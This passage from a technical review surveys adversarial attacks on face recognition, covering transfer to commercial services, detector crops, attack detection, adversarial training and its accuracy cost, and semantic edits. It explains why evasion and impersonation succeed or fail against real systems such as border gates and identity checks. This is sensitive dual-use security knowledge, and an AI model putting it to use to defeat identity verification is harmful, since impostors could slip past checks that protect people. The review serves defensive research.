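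These results are from 2020 and 2021, and companies can change their models without notice. However, *Face-Off* followed commercial services for two years and found that they had added no defences against altered photographs.

The size of the effect also depended on the program used. *Ulixes* (2020) compared three programs that alter photographs to protect people from recognition: Ulixes, Face-Off and Fawkes. Face++ correctly identified 96% of unaltered test photographs, 45% of those altered with Ulixes, 65% with Face-Off and 90% with Fawkes. The noise that Face-Off added was plainly visible.

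### Recent tests with visible edits and synthetic faces

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include commercial services, but they test other kinds of change, so they do not show whether the services have become more robust to small pixel changes.

*DiffAttack* edits faces with an image generator. Its average pixel error corresponds to a typical change of about 15 steps per value, well beyond the usual budgets, even if the result looks natural. For Face++, the paper reports only confidence scores on a few example pictures, such as 76.6 out of 100. TIP-IM, an older method in the same comparison that uses pixel noise, scored up to 75.7. This hints that Face++ still responds to such noise, but a few examples cannot give a success rate, and the paper describes visible artefacts in the TIP-IM pictures.

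*Adv-CPG* (2025), whose method generates new portraits, reports average confidence scores of about 77.5 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports averages for these two services. An average score does not show how many pictures passed the threshold.

*SAP-DIFF* (2025) does give success rates, for visible patches on the face:

| Service | Patch computed on FaceNet | Patch computed on several models |
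|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| iFLYTEK | 6% | 19.5% |
| Aliyun | 0% | 5.5% |

Using several source models made Face++ easy to attack but had little effect on Aliyun, so a high success rate on one service is weak evidence that the attack will work on another. The low success rates with FaceNet as the only source model are also consistent with its poor record in that role.

The attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* creates a synthetic face instead of altering a photograph. The face looks like someone other than the target, for example a person of another gender, but the service matches it with the target. Using similarity scores from Amazon for 100 comparison pictures, the attack succeeded 67% to 94% of the time at Amazon's default threshold, depending on the test photographs and the method for generating faces. At the stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for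 law enforcement, the success rate was at most 13.7% in the main tests and reached 41% in a further comparison.

Without the scores, the success rate at the default threshold was 48% or 24% on LFW, depending on the gender of the synthetic face, and almost zero on a more varied collection. These results show that people and the service can disagree completely about who is in a picture, but they are not evidence about imperceptible noise.

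### The same network with a different crop

An attack can fail on a complete system even when the attacker has the right network. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, used one ArcFace model both to compute attacks and to verify faces, and changed only the preprocessing. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities and combined the model with seven face detectors. The table gives results for LowKey, an attack with a budget of 8 steps. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the cosine similarity between the altered photograph and the original, which would be close to 1 without an attack:

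| Detector the attack was built for | Same detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% (−0.58) | – | 66% (0.39) | 96% (0.56) |
| OpenCV | 100% (−0.60) | 94% (0.35) | – | 97% (0.52) |
| MediaPipe | 100% (−0.60) | 57% (0.67) | 22% (0.67) | 99% (0.42) |
| CenterFace | 100% (−0.61) | 58% (0.68) | 22% (0.71) | 80% (0.72) |

Similarity scores show more clearly than success rates how much an attack weakens under a different detector. The attack built for CenterFace left a similarity of about 0.7 under all three other detectors, but its success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. The rates varied because each combination of detector and model had its own threshold, set at a false accept rate of 5%, and some thresholds were much easier to fall below than others. At a lower false accept rate, all of these dodging rates would probably be higher.

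The loss occurs because detectors draw different boxes around the same face. Suppose the system's box has the same centre as the one the attacker assumed but is 20% wider. After resizing to 112 pixels, the face is a sixth smaller, and the corner of an eye that was 30 pixels from the centre is now 25 pixels away. The noise shrinks and moves with the face, but the attacker chose each change using the network's gradient for the old position and size, and the gradient for the new ones can differ. Shrinking also blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine patterns.

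Two other results fit this explanation. MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace draw similar boxes, and LowKey succeeded at least 98% of the time among them. The method of resizing, which affects how pixels blend but leaves every part of the face in the same place, made little difference to most attacks. (A momentum attack built with the crudest method was an exception, but it was also weak when the system used that same method.)

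Croft and colleagues analysed the attacks built for CenterFace and found that the overlap between two boxes explained only about 15% of the variation in how much strength the attacks lost. They suggest that a different crop also changes which regions of the face matter most to the network.

The noise can also move the box. When the researchers ran MTCNN again on photographs altered for MTCNN, the new box overlapped the old one by about 94%. This small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. The results in the table use the box from the original photograph, so they somewhat overstate how well the attacks would work in a complete system.

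ArcFace recognises people under all seven detectors, so the patterns it uses to identify them must largely survive a change of crop. A perturbation that loses most of its effect after such a change must therefore partly exploit the network's response to pixels in exact positions. Some effect usually remained, since a similarity of 0.7 is still well below 1, and this remaining effect is more likely to come from reversed identity features.

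Transfer rates measured on already cropped faces reflect only differences between networks, but complete systems also differ in how they preprocess images. The loss of transfer could be larger for impersonation than for dodging, but Croft and colleagues tested only dodging.

An attacker can recover some of the lost success by averaging over several crops, for the same reason that averaging over models helps. Averaging over crops raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90% when the attack started from MTCNN and the system used OpenCV. The average could include OpenCV's own crop, so the gain may be smaller for a detector the attacker has never seen. Zhong and Deng's strongest attacks also varied the face's position and size, which may help explain why their perturbations worked on commercial services.

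### Detecting altered photographs

Another network may detect a change that people overlook. In the *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, which Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues organised for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), teams had to separate attacked from clean photographs. The teams trained their entries on ten kinds of attack. The organisers then tested the entries on high-quality pictures like those in visa applications, using four attacks, three of which were new to the teams. The organisers had computed the gradient attacks on a public ArcFace model.

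| Entry | Attacked photographs missed | Clean photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |

The winning detector would score an attacked photograph above a clean one 99.95% of the time. The best detectors were almost perfect against gradient attacks. They had more trouble with a grid of black lines, which is easy to see but was not among the training attacks. On the grid, the same figure fell to 77% for Team-Roma and stayed above 93% for the other leading entries. The detectors had apparently learned the traces of particular attacks better than any general difference between clean and altered faces.

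False alarms could be the bigger problem in practice. If one photograph in 10,000 is an attack, the winning detector would flag about 347 honest applicants for every attacker. Team-Roma's detector would flag 43, but it would miss about one attack in eleven. The challenge also did not test attacks that take the detector into account, although an attacker who expects a detector could include it when computing the attack.

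In a second track, teams tried to recognise people correctly despite the attacks. Team-Roma won with a FaceNet model and blurred input. Its success may be partly due to the mismatch between FaceNet and the ArcFace source model, as well as to the blur. Depending on the attack, gradient-based impersonation succeeded against it 6% or 20% of the time, and gradient-based dodging 14% or 41%. An adversarially trained entry did worse, but it was a poor test of that defence because its error rate was 39% even on clean photographs. Tremoço and colleagues found that visible damage, such as the grid, harmed the leading entries far more than the gradient attacks did.

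### From an uploaded file to a border gate

The attacks on commercial services all used uploaded files, which let the attacker control every pixel value. At a border gate or on a phone, the system's own camera takes the picture, so an attacker would have to print the perturbation, show it on a screen or wear it. Lighting, angle, focus and camera noise would then affect how it was recorded, and a shift of 8 steps per pixel value is unlikely to survive intact. Attacks through a camera therefore usually rely on visible patches or accessories. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) notes that existing attacks of this kind either need many queries or transfer poorly, though its own patch transferred from ArcFace to FaceNet.

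Small pixel changes are a more direct threat where people supply their own pictures, as they do on social media and in some applications for accounts or documents. A liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, does not necessarily help there, because the person can be real and the reference picture deceptive. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, the researchers uploaded synthetic profile pictures to the dating services Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, then passed the live check with their own faces. The experiment did not test small pixel changes, but the same weakness could arise with them if an applicant supplies the reference photograph.

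Limits on attempts mainly stop attackers who learn from a system's answers. The same 2025 patch study lists Microsoft's limits as 20 requests a minute for free accounts and 10 a second by default for paid ones. At those rates, 10,000 queries take a little over eight hours on a free account and about 17 minutes on a paid one. A phone or bank that locks users out after a few failures is much stricter, but a transfer attack may need only one attempt.

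*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) studied attackers who have 5 to 30 attempts and use faces that each match many people. Attackers who spent at most $100 on access to the commercial service that the target system uses succeeded more often than someone trying ordinary faces. With ordinary faces, at least one of 30 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time at a false accept rate of one in a thousand, and about 0.003% of the time at one in a million.

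A human reviewer could catch most impersonation by small pixel changes, because the altered photograph still shows the attacker, not the victim. But many systems involve a reviewer only after a mismatch, and a successful impersonation produces a match. Dodging, in which the attacker avoids being matched, is more likely to reach a reviewer at a border gate, where a failed match sends the traveller to an officer. In a search for a wanted person, a missed match usually raises no alarm, so nobody looks at the photograph.

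## Adversarial training of face models and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training is a defense that changes the face model itself, unlike filters and detectors. It trains the model on photographs perturbed to mislead it, each labeled with the right person. If face models rely on fragile patterns that help tell people apart, this training should make them stop using some of those patterns and lose some accuracy. In published experiments, the loss of accuracy on LFW ranges from zero to 14 percentage points.

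### The training objective

Yang and colleagues write the objective for a face model as

min over ω and W of the average over i of [ max over allowed ηᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W) ]

Here f is the network with weights ω, xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ is the person in it, and ηᵢ is a perturbation within the budget. W contains one vector for each training person, used as that person's centre, and L is the classification loss.

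Given a training photograph of Anna, the inner maximization looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which usually means making Anna look like someone else to the network. Nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly, so Yang and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is much like the iterative attacks described earlier. They take nine steps that each move every pixel value by 1, and cap the total change at 8. The outer minimization then treats the result as an ordinary training photograph of Anna. It adjusts ω and the centres in W to bring the embedding closer to Anna's centre than to anyone else's. By the time the same photograph comes up again, the network has changed and the old perturbation may no longer fool it, so the search has to start again.

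After training, developers discard W and use the network to compare strangers, although no term in the objective concerns strangers. They hope that a network which keeps every allowed version of Anna's photograph near her centre will also keep every allowed version of a stranger's photograph near its original embedding. An attacker could then neither dodge nor impersonate. But the inner search attacks the labels of training identities, whereas a real attacker targets the embedding of a particular photograph. For their TALFW experiments, Zhong and Deng trained on attacks that target embeddings because these had worked better against face models.

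### TRADES and triplet losses

Yang and colleagues also tested TRADES, a method that keeps the unaltered photograph in the objective. For each photograph x it minimizes

L(x) + β × max over allowed η of D(x, x + η)

where D measures how much the perturbation changes the model's output. The first term teaches the network who is in the photograph, and the second only asks it to give the same answer after the perturbation. A larger β buys more stability at the expense of clean accuracy. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which tests adversarial training on detectors of manipulated media, describes the added term as an explicit balance between the two.

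Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, applied the same idea directly to embeddings. They pair a photograph x with a photograph t of someone else, and compute a perturbation η that moves the embedding of x towards that of t. They then add this penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

max(0, m + ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² − ‖f(x + η) − f(t)‖²)

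The penalty is zero only if the perturbed photograph is closer to its original than to the other person's photograph by at least m. Suppose m is 0.2 and, after the attack, the embedding is at a squared distance of 0.9 from the original and 0.8 from the other person's photograph. The penalty is then 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.3, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Because the penalty is computed from photographs and not labels, its form does not depend on how many people are in the training set.

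*StyleAT* uses three triplet losses at once, one for unaltered photographs, one for photographs with semantic edits, and one for photographs with both semantic edits and pixel noise. After applying the perturbation, it picks the most similar photograph of someone else in the batch for each pair of photographs of one person. The network therefore trains on the person in the batch it is most likely to confuse with the one in the pair.

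All these methods require a lot of computation because the attack has to be recomputed throughout training. An ordinary training step takes one pass forward through the network and one back. Nine attack steps add nine more of each, so training takes roughly ten times as long. A weaker attack takes less computation but may make the training less effective. *StyleAT* needs about four days on eight graphics processors for each network, with only 52,269 pairs of photographs, and finding good settings required repeating the training several times. Much of that time goes into generating the semantic edits, which pixel attacks do not need. Zhong and Deng saved time by fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network, which usually took no more than three passes through the data.

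### RobFR's results

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest change that fools a model on each LFW pair and reported the median. The table compares ordinary with adversarial training for five losses, under a 20-step attack with full access to the model. The changes are in steps per pixel value. The softmax row assumes that the benchmark's basic PGD model, for which it names no special loss, used softmax:

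| Loss | LFW accuracy | Median change for dodging | Median change for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% → 91.3% | 1.66 → 10.34 | 1.41 → 10.23 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% → 88.9% | 1.50 → 9.88 | 1.25 → 12.69 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% → 85.0% | 1.41 → 9.88 | 0.92 → 10.64 |
| CosFace | 99.7% → 86.2% | 1.78 → 9.83 | 1.09 → 10.02 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% → 87.7% | 1.72 → 9.89 | 1.25 → 11.42 |

Dodging the undefended CosFace model took a median change of 1.78, the largest among the 15 ordinary models. The basic PGD model required a change almost six times as large. TRADES was slightly more robust, at 10.59 for dodging and 10.30 for impersonation, with 91.0% accuracy. Compressing photographs as JPEG files before recognition raised the dodging median only to 2.77, though accuracy stayed at 99.6%.

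The robustness evidently carries over to people who were not in the training data. The models were adversarially trained on WebFace, yet on LFW the typical attack needed a change larger than the 8 steps they had trained against.

Adversarial training causes a severe loss of accuracy. An adversarially trained model with 91.3% accuracy gets about 520 of LFW's 6,000 pairs wrong, whereas the ordinary softmax model gets about 24 wrong. The margin losses, which were designed to improve face models, made the result worse. AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same formula but differ by 1.2 points after adversarial training, so small differences between rows mean little.

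Yang and colleagues do not say which photographs they used to train the undefended models, so part of the gap may come from different training data rather than adversarial training. That part is probably very small, because an ordinary ArcFace model trained on WebFace in Zhong and Deng's 2019 experiments scored 99.5% on LFW, 0.2 points below RobFR's undefended ArcFace model. The architecture does not explain the gap for ArcFace and CosFace, since *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes RobFR's adversarially trained versions as the same kind of 50-layer network as the undefended ones.

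### Adversarially trained models that stay above 99%

Zhong and Deng's TALFW experiment seems to contradict these results. Their ordinary ArcFace model, a ResNet-50 trained on MS-Celeb-1M, scored 99.78% on LFW and 54.15% on the altered photographs. The adversarially trained version scored 99.62% and 82.17%. Adversarial training therefore recovered about three fifths of the accuracy lost to the attack, and reduced accuracy on normal photographs by only 0.16 points, or about ten pairs.

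Zhong and Deng's adversarially trained model lost little accuracy partly because of how they chose it. They required defended models to keep an accuracy of at least 99% on LFW, and none of RobFR's adversarially trained models would have qualified. The rule is sensible for a product, but it made the small loss of accuracy a condition of the experiment rather than a finding.

The test was also much easier, because Zhong and Deng had computed the TALFW perturbations in advance on other models rather than on the defended one. Blurring the photographs worked almost as well as adversarial training on this test. An attacker with access to the defended model could search for its remaining weaknesses, as the attacks in the RobFR table do.

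The 2019 experiments come closer to a fair comparison, because Zhong and Deng gave the attacker full access. They tried to pass off each of LFW's 13,233 photographs as each of five chosen people, at a false accept rate of one in a thousand. They also measured accuracy on YouTube Faces (YTF), a test with video clips that is harder than LFW. "Adversarial examples" in the table means fine-tuning on perturbed photographs without the triplet penalty:

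| Training data and method | Impersonation, ε = 5 | Impersonation, ε = 10 | LFW | YTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| WebFace, adversarial examples | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| WebFace, triplet penalty | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2, adversarial examples | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
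| VGGFace2, triplet penalty | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, adversarial examples | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, triplet penalty | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% | 96.9% |

These models kept nearly all their accuracy on LFW and became much harder to attack at ε = 5. The loss in accuracy was clearer on YTF, where fine-tuning on adversarial examples lowered it by 0.5 to 0.9 points. The triplet penalty gave better robustness at ε = 10 in all three comparisons, though only slightly on MS-Celeb-1M.

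Stronger attacks than the one in this test would probably raise the success rates in the table. This attack took only about 13 steps at ε = 10 and used the same kind of calculation that the networks were trained against. A network can learn to resist one kind of attack while staying vulnerable to others. In Zhong and Deng's tests on handwritten digits, a network trained on one-step attacks correctly classified 99.9% of one-step adversarial examples, slightly more than for normal digits, but only 3.1% of multi-step ones. The face models were trained against a multi-step attack, so they should resist such attacks much better than that network did.

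The threshold also differs from RobFR's. At a false accept rate of one in a thousand, impersonation is harder than at the threshold that gives the best LFW accuracy. The 2019 results suggest that fine-tuning and keeping unaltered photographs in the objective can add some robustness with little loss of accuracy, at least on LFW. Because of the differences in method, the results don't prove that RobFR's models lost accuracy unnecessarily.

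### What LFW accuracy hides

LFW accuracy is a poor guide to performance at the thresholds that deployed systems use. A rough calculation shows how much it may hide. Suppose that the scores of same-person pairs and of different-person pairs each follow a normal distribution, with equal spread. The accuracy at the best threshold then determines how far apart the two distributions are, and from that one can work out what share of same-person pairs the system would accept at stricter thresholds:

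| Accuracy at the best threshold | Accepted at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 | Accepted at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.78% | 99.5% | 83% |
| 99.62% | 98.8% | 72% |
| 91.3% | 36% | 2% |

The 0.16 points that Zhong and Deng's model lost would become 11 points at one in a million. Real scores do not follow normal distributions exactly, especially in the tails, and a difference of ten pairs on LFW could be chance. The table is therefore not an estimate of that model's performance, but it shows that a loss of accuracy too small to measure on LFW could matter a great deal at a border gate.

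Measuring how much accuracy face models actually lose through adversarial training would take a larger test set than LFW. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, face verification standards require a false match rate of at most one in ten thousand, and LFW has too few pairs of different people to test a rate that low.

### Why faces might lose more than objects

In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes the classifier ignore all the weakly predictive features, and its accuracy falls to that of the one robust feature. Adversarial training should cause a similar loss on faces if fragile patterns help to identify people.

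Adversarial training could reduce accuracy more for faces than for objects because faces differ less from one another. A truck and a frog differ in outline, colour and surroundings, and most of those differences remain when each pixel value changes by up to 8 steps. Two women of the same age with the same hairstyle may differ mainly in the shape of an eyelid or the texture of their skin. Some of these details have so little contrast that an attacker can hide or imitate them within that limit.

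The accuracy lost to adversarial training matters more at strict thresholds. A simplified system might check 20 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all people, and accept a pair only if all the features agree. It would wrongly accept about one pair of strangers in a million, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If adversarial training removed ten of the features, the rate would rise to about one in a thousand. On LFW, this would add only about three errors in 6,000 pairs, too few to notice, but at a border gate the system would let through a thousand times as many impostors. An object classifier choosing among ten classes needs far fewer features, so losing some does less harm.

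### Or too little data and too small a network?

Adversarial training might instead reduce accuracy because robustness is hard to learn. On this view, features that are both accurate and robust exist, but the network has too few training photographs or too few weights to learn them.

A shortage of data can look like a conflict between accuracy and robustness, as a small example shows. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 5. Each number's mean is the label multiplied by +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern that the classifier has to learn. An attacker may shift each number by 0.5, which is too little to reverse any of the means, so a classifier that knows the pattern is almost perfect with or without an attack. Another classifier estimates the pattern by averaging its training examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the averages as weights. With one example,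 it is right more than 99.9% of the time on unaltered inputs but almost never under attack, so a researcher might conclude that the task has no robust solution. With 25 examples, it is right almost every time in both cases.

Network size can matter in a similar way. In adversarial training, a network must give the right answer for every photograph within the budget around each training photograph, so it has to fit a more complicated function. Zhong and Deng tested their triplet penalty on handwritten digits with networks of different sizes. With a small margin, accuracy on both normal and attacked digits rose with size up to a ten-layer network and then levelled off. In LeNet-5, a small network, raising the margin improved robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy. An 18-layer network did well on both at every margin. Zhong and Deng concluded that a network needs a certain amount of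 computing power for a given task before it can learn both normal and adversarial examples.

Some of the face results fit this explanation too. The margin losses make classification harder even without an attack, and in RobFR they led to the lowest accuracies after adversarial training. With the 2019 triplet penalty, a ResNet-50 was least robust at ε = 10 when trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which has 85,164 people. WebFace and VGGFace2 have about 10,000 each. More training data alone therefore did not improve robustness, perhaps because the same network had to separate many more people. Fine-tuning the MS-Celeb-1M model on VGGFace2 lowered the success rate of impersonation from 61.4% to 19.5%, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on LFW was 99.5%.

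The question is also unsettled in object classification. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 82.6% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one of the best recent training methods with an 18-layer network, compared with 95.3% clean accuracy for the ordinary ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues. When the paper's closest competitor was trained with a larger perturbation budget, its clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while its robust accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The network may have been too small for the harder task. But the larger budget would also make it stop using features that survive the usual attack but not the stronger one, which would reduce clean accuracy without making the network more robust in the test.

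The two explanations lead to different predictions for face models. If the drop in accuracy comes from a lack of data or capacity, it should keep shrinking as researchers train larger networks on more photographs with the same method. If useful non-robust features are the cause, part of the drop should remain however large the network is. Testing these predictions would take a series of face models that differ only in size and training data, with accuracy measured at a strict threshold. The experiments above do not separate the two explanations because they changed the training method, the data and the test together.

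### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) trained ordinary and adversarially trained Inception-V3 networks to identify known people. The adversarial training used ten-step attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.3% on the FaceScrub dataset and from 91.2% to 83.4% on CelebA, so errors roughly doubled on both. Adversarial training thus reduces accuracy even when a model only has to recognise the people it was trained on. The CelebA comparison is less certain because the ordinary model started from the FaceScrub network and the adversarially trained one may not have.

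*StyleAT* found no clear loss of accuracy. One of its two adversarially trained networks accepted 99.5% of same-person pairs from LFW, up from 99.1% before adversarial training, and still accepted every pair from a second collection. The other gained as much on LFW but fell from 100% to 99.4% on the second collection. However, the test used only 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from the second collection, so each of these changes amounts to a single pair. The threshold was also lenient, with a false accept rate of 1%. The test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points at that threshold, and it could not have detected a larger loss at a stricter one.

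### Differences between groups of people

Average accuracy can also hide losses that fall mainly on some groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that the large training datasets represent demographic groups very unevenly. If adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, groups with fewer photographs could lose more accuracy. This is a conjecture, and a brief literature search found no study that compares adversarially trained face models by demographic group.

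The closest evidence comes from *FairDeFace* (Das and Nilizadeh, 2025), which ran more than 500 experiments on seven tools that hide faces from recognition systems and found biases against some gender or racial groups. These results show that changes to photographs can affect groups differently, but they don't show which groups a robust model would serve worse.

A study of whether adversarial training affects some groups more than others would need to use one threshold for everyone. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition*, most research still reports accuracy with a separate threshold for each group, which can hide differences in their error rates. Suppose adversarial training raises the similarity scores of different-person pairs in one group by half a standard deviation, and those of same-person pairs by the same amount. The group's accuracy with its own threshold would not change.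 But if scores are normally distributed and a common threshold gives everyone else a false accept rate of one in a thousand, the system would wrongly accept strangers from that group almost five times as often as it does for everyone else.

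## Attacks that adversarially trained face models do not resist

Adversarial training makes a face model somewhat less accurate and protects it mainly against changes like those it trained on. The protection weakens when attacks are limited by a different measure of the change. Yang and colleagues trained their models against changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel value. They then tested the models against attacks with that per-pixel limit and against attacks with a Euclidean limit, which restricts the root mean square of all the changes but lets a single value change by any amount.

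Dodging the basic adversarially trained model took a change 5.8 times as large as dodging an ordinary CosFace model under the per-pixel measure (10.34 steps against 1.78), but only 2.6 times as large under the Euclidean measure (2.37 against 0.91). The gap between the two measures was wider for SphereFace, where adversarial training raised the necessary change 6.6-fold under the per-pixel measure and 2.2-fold under the Euclidean measure.

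A perturbation with a root mean square of 2.37 can shift every value by 2.37 steps, or shift one value in a hundred by about 24 steps and leave the rest unchanged. The models' training included no shifts as large as 24 steps.

### Why protection follows the changes used in training

The search for a bad perturbation during training looks only inside the allowed set, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for weaknesses outside it. In the toy model with one strong number and 10,000 weak ones, adversarial training makes a classifier rely on the first number alone. The table compares it with a classifier that averages the weak numbers, and gives the smallest change that brings a typical input to the decision boundary:

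| Classifier | Largest shift of any one number | Euclidean length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak numbers | 0.03 | 3 |
| First number only | 1 | 1 |

If the attacker may shift every number a little, the classifier that uses only the first number is 33 times harder to fool than the one that averages. But if the only limit is on the total Euclidean length of the change, the attacker can put the whole change into the first number, and the same classifier is three times easier to fool. The face models did gain some protection under the Euclidean measure, probably because no single pixel value matters as much to them as the first number does in this example.

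### Perturbations computed on ordinary models

Attackers who stay within a per-pixel limit can also succeed, even without access to the defended model. Zhou and colleagues tested impersonation on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same four face models, always computing the perturbation on an ordinary model. The budget was again 10 steps per pixel value, and the "strong" attack in the table is their own method with retrained copies of the source:

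| Source → target | Plain attack: ordinary target | Plain attack: defended target | Strong attack: ordinary target | Strong attack: defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace → IRSE50 | 73.4% | 4.5% | 98.2% | 66.4% |
| IRSE50 → MobileFace | 79.1% | 5.7% | 98.3% | 59.7% |
| IR152 → FaceNet | 9.3% | 3.6% | 90.3% | 42.0% |
| FaceNet → IR152 | 7.8% | 7.5% | 42.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of all 12 pairings | 23.6% | 5.0% | 80.8% | 51.1% |

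Adversarial training looks like a good defense against the plain attack. It removed nearly all of the unusually high transfer between MobileFace and IRSE50, as one would expect if the training stops a model from using fragile patterns that other models also use.

The strong attack still succeeded about half the time. The defended models and the ordinary source models must therefore respond to some of the same patterns, which a change of 10 steps can alter. The plain attack mostly missed these patterns. With MobileFace as the source, the plain attack's average success rate on the four defended models was 5.2%. Using retrained copies of the source raised the rate to 32.9%, and disturbing the copies' internal activations raised it to 59.0%.

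Adversarial examples made on FaceNet even fooled the defended IR152 slightly more often than the ordinary one. When the attacker had the ordinary version of a defended network, the strong attack succeeded 54% to 74% of the time. Success rates were lower on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, where they averaged 40% across the 12 defended pairings.

### Edits to age, pose and lighting

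Semantic edits have no pixel budget. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, searched for such edits with StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers (a latent code) into a picture of a face. Moving the code in certain directions changes the pose, age, gender, smile or eyeglasses. The researchers limited each movement so that, in their judgement, the person stayed the same.

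The models had to pick the right person out of 100,000 generated identities. Under attack, ArcFace was still right 84.9% of the time, and two versions of FaceNet 76.9% and 71.0%. For all three models, the attack used the largest part of its allowed change on eyeglasses.

BoundStyle, the attack in *StyleAT*, can move the code in any direction up to a total distance β. It first finds a code that reproduces the photograph almost exactly and adjusts the generator to that face. It then takes 30 gradient steps that lower the face model's similarity score between the edited picture and the enrolled photograph, pulling the code back whenever it passes the limit. The most common edits aged the face, changed the lighting, reshaped the nose, smoothed the skin, turned the head or altered the width of the face.

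To defend against these edits, the researchers fine-tuned two ordinary face networks on a weighted sum of the three triplet losses described earlier:

L = λ₁ × L(unaltered) + λ₂ × L(edited) + λ₃ × L(edited, with pixel noise)

The weights add up to 1. The ResNet used weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and the other network, a RepVGG, used 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. To save time, the attack in training took only three steps. The noise could change each pixel value by up to 24 steps. The table gives the share of same-person pairs from LFW that each network accepted when the attacker had full access to it. DiffPrivate is an attack by other researchers that edits faces with a diffusion model, and the defended networks had not met it in training:

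| Network | Unaltered | BoundStyle, β = 1 | BoundStyle, β = 2 | BoundStyle, β = 3 | DiffPrivate, largest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| ResNet, defended | 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 47.2% |
| RepVGG, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| RepVGG, defended | 99.5% | 97.2% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 50.0% |

On a second photo collection, VGG-Face, clean accuracy again hardly changed, but the defense helped less. At β = 3, it added only 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points.

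The paper's headline gains are much larger than those in the table. Its introduction reports gains of up to 28.6 percentage points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, while the detailed results give 33.3 and 50.9. The gains are this large only when the attacker computes the edits on the undefended network and doesn't know about the defense. In the same test, defenses not designed for such edits gained at most 6.0 points against BoundStyle. An attacker with full access to the defended network still defeats it about half the time with the largest edits.

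### Do people still see the same person?

The researchers also asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table compares their answers on same-person pairs with the average for seven ordinary face models:

| Edit to one photograph | People | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | 99% | 99% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 65% | 93% | 81% |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 48% | 74% | 60% |
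| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| DiffPrivate, largest edit | 47% | 35% | 16% |

People did worse than the models at every strength of BoundStyle. Matching strangers is hard for people even without edits, but at β = 3 they recognised only a third of the pairs as the same person. Many of the pairs the models rejected at β = 3 may therefore no longer look like the same person to anyone, so it isn't clear that a model should accept them. The researchers describe their largest edits as stress tests. There is better evidence of a real weakness at β = 1, where the defense removed more than half of the ResNet's errors on LFW.

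The pattern reverses for DiffPrivate's largest edits, on which the models did worse than people. This may be because DiffPrivate changes something in the picture that people don't see.

### Hidden noise in a semantic attack

*StyleAT* gives evidence that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise to its visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine patterns but hardly affect a person's apparent age or pose, weakened DiffPrivate considerably but had little effect on BoundStyle. Adding pixel noise to the training also raised the ResNet's accuracy on LFW by up to 9.3 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but changed it by only about one point in either direction against BoundStyle.

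The researchers also separated the changes each method made to the pictures into coarse and fine patterns. More than 90% of the energy of BoundStyle's changes lay within a frequency radius of about 15, compared with about 30 for DiffPrivate, so DiffPrivate relied more on fine detail. Fine detail can be visible, but this result and the effect of the filters together make hidden noise a likely part of the explanation.

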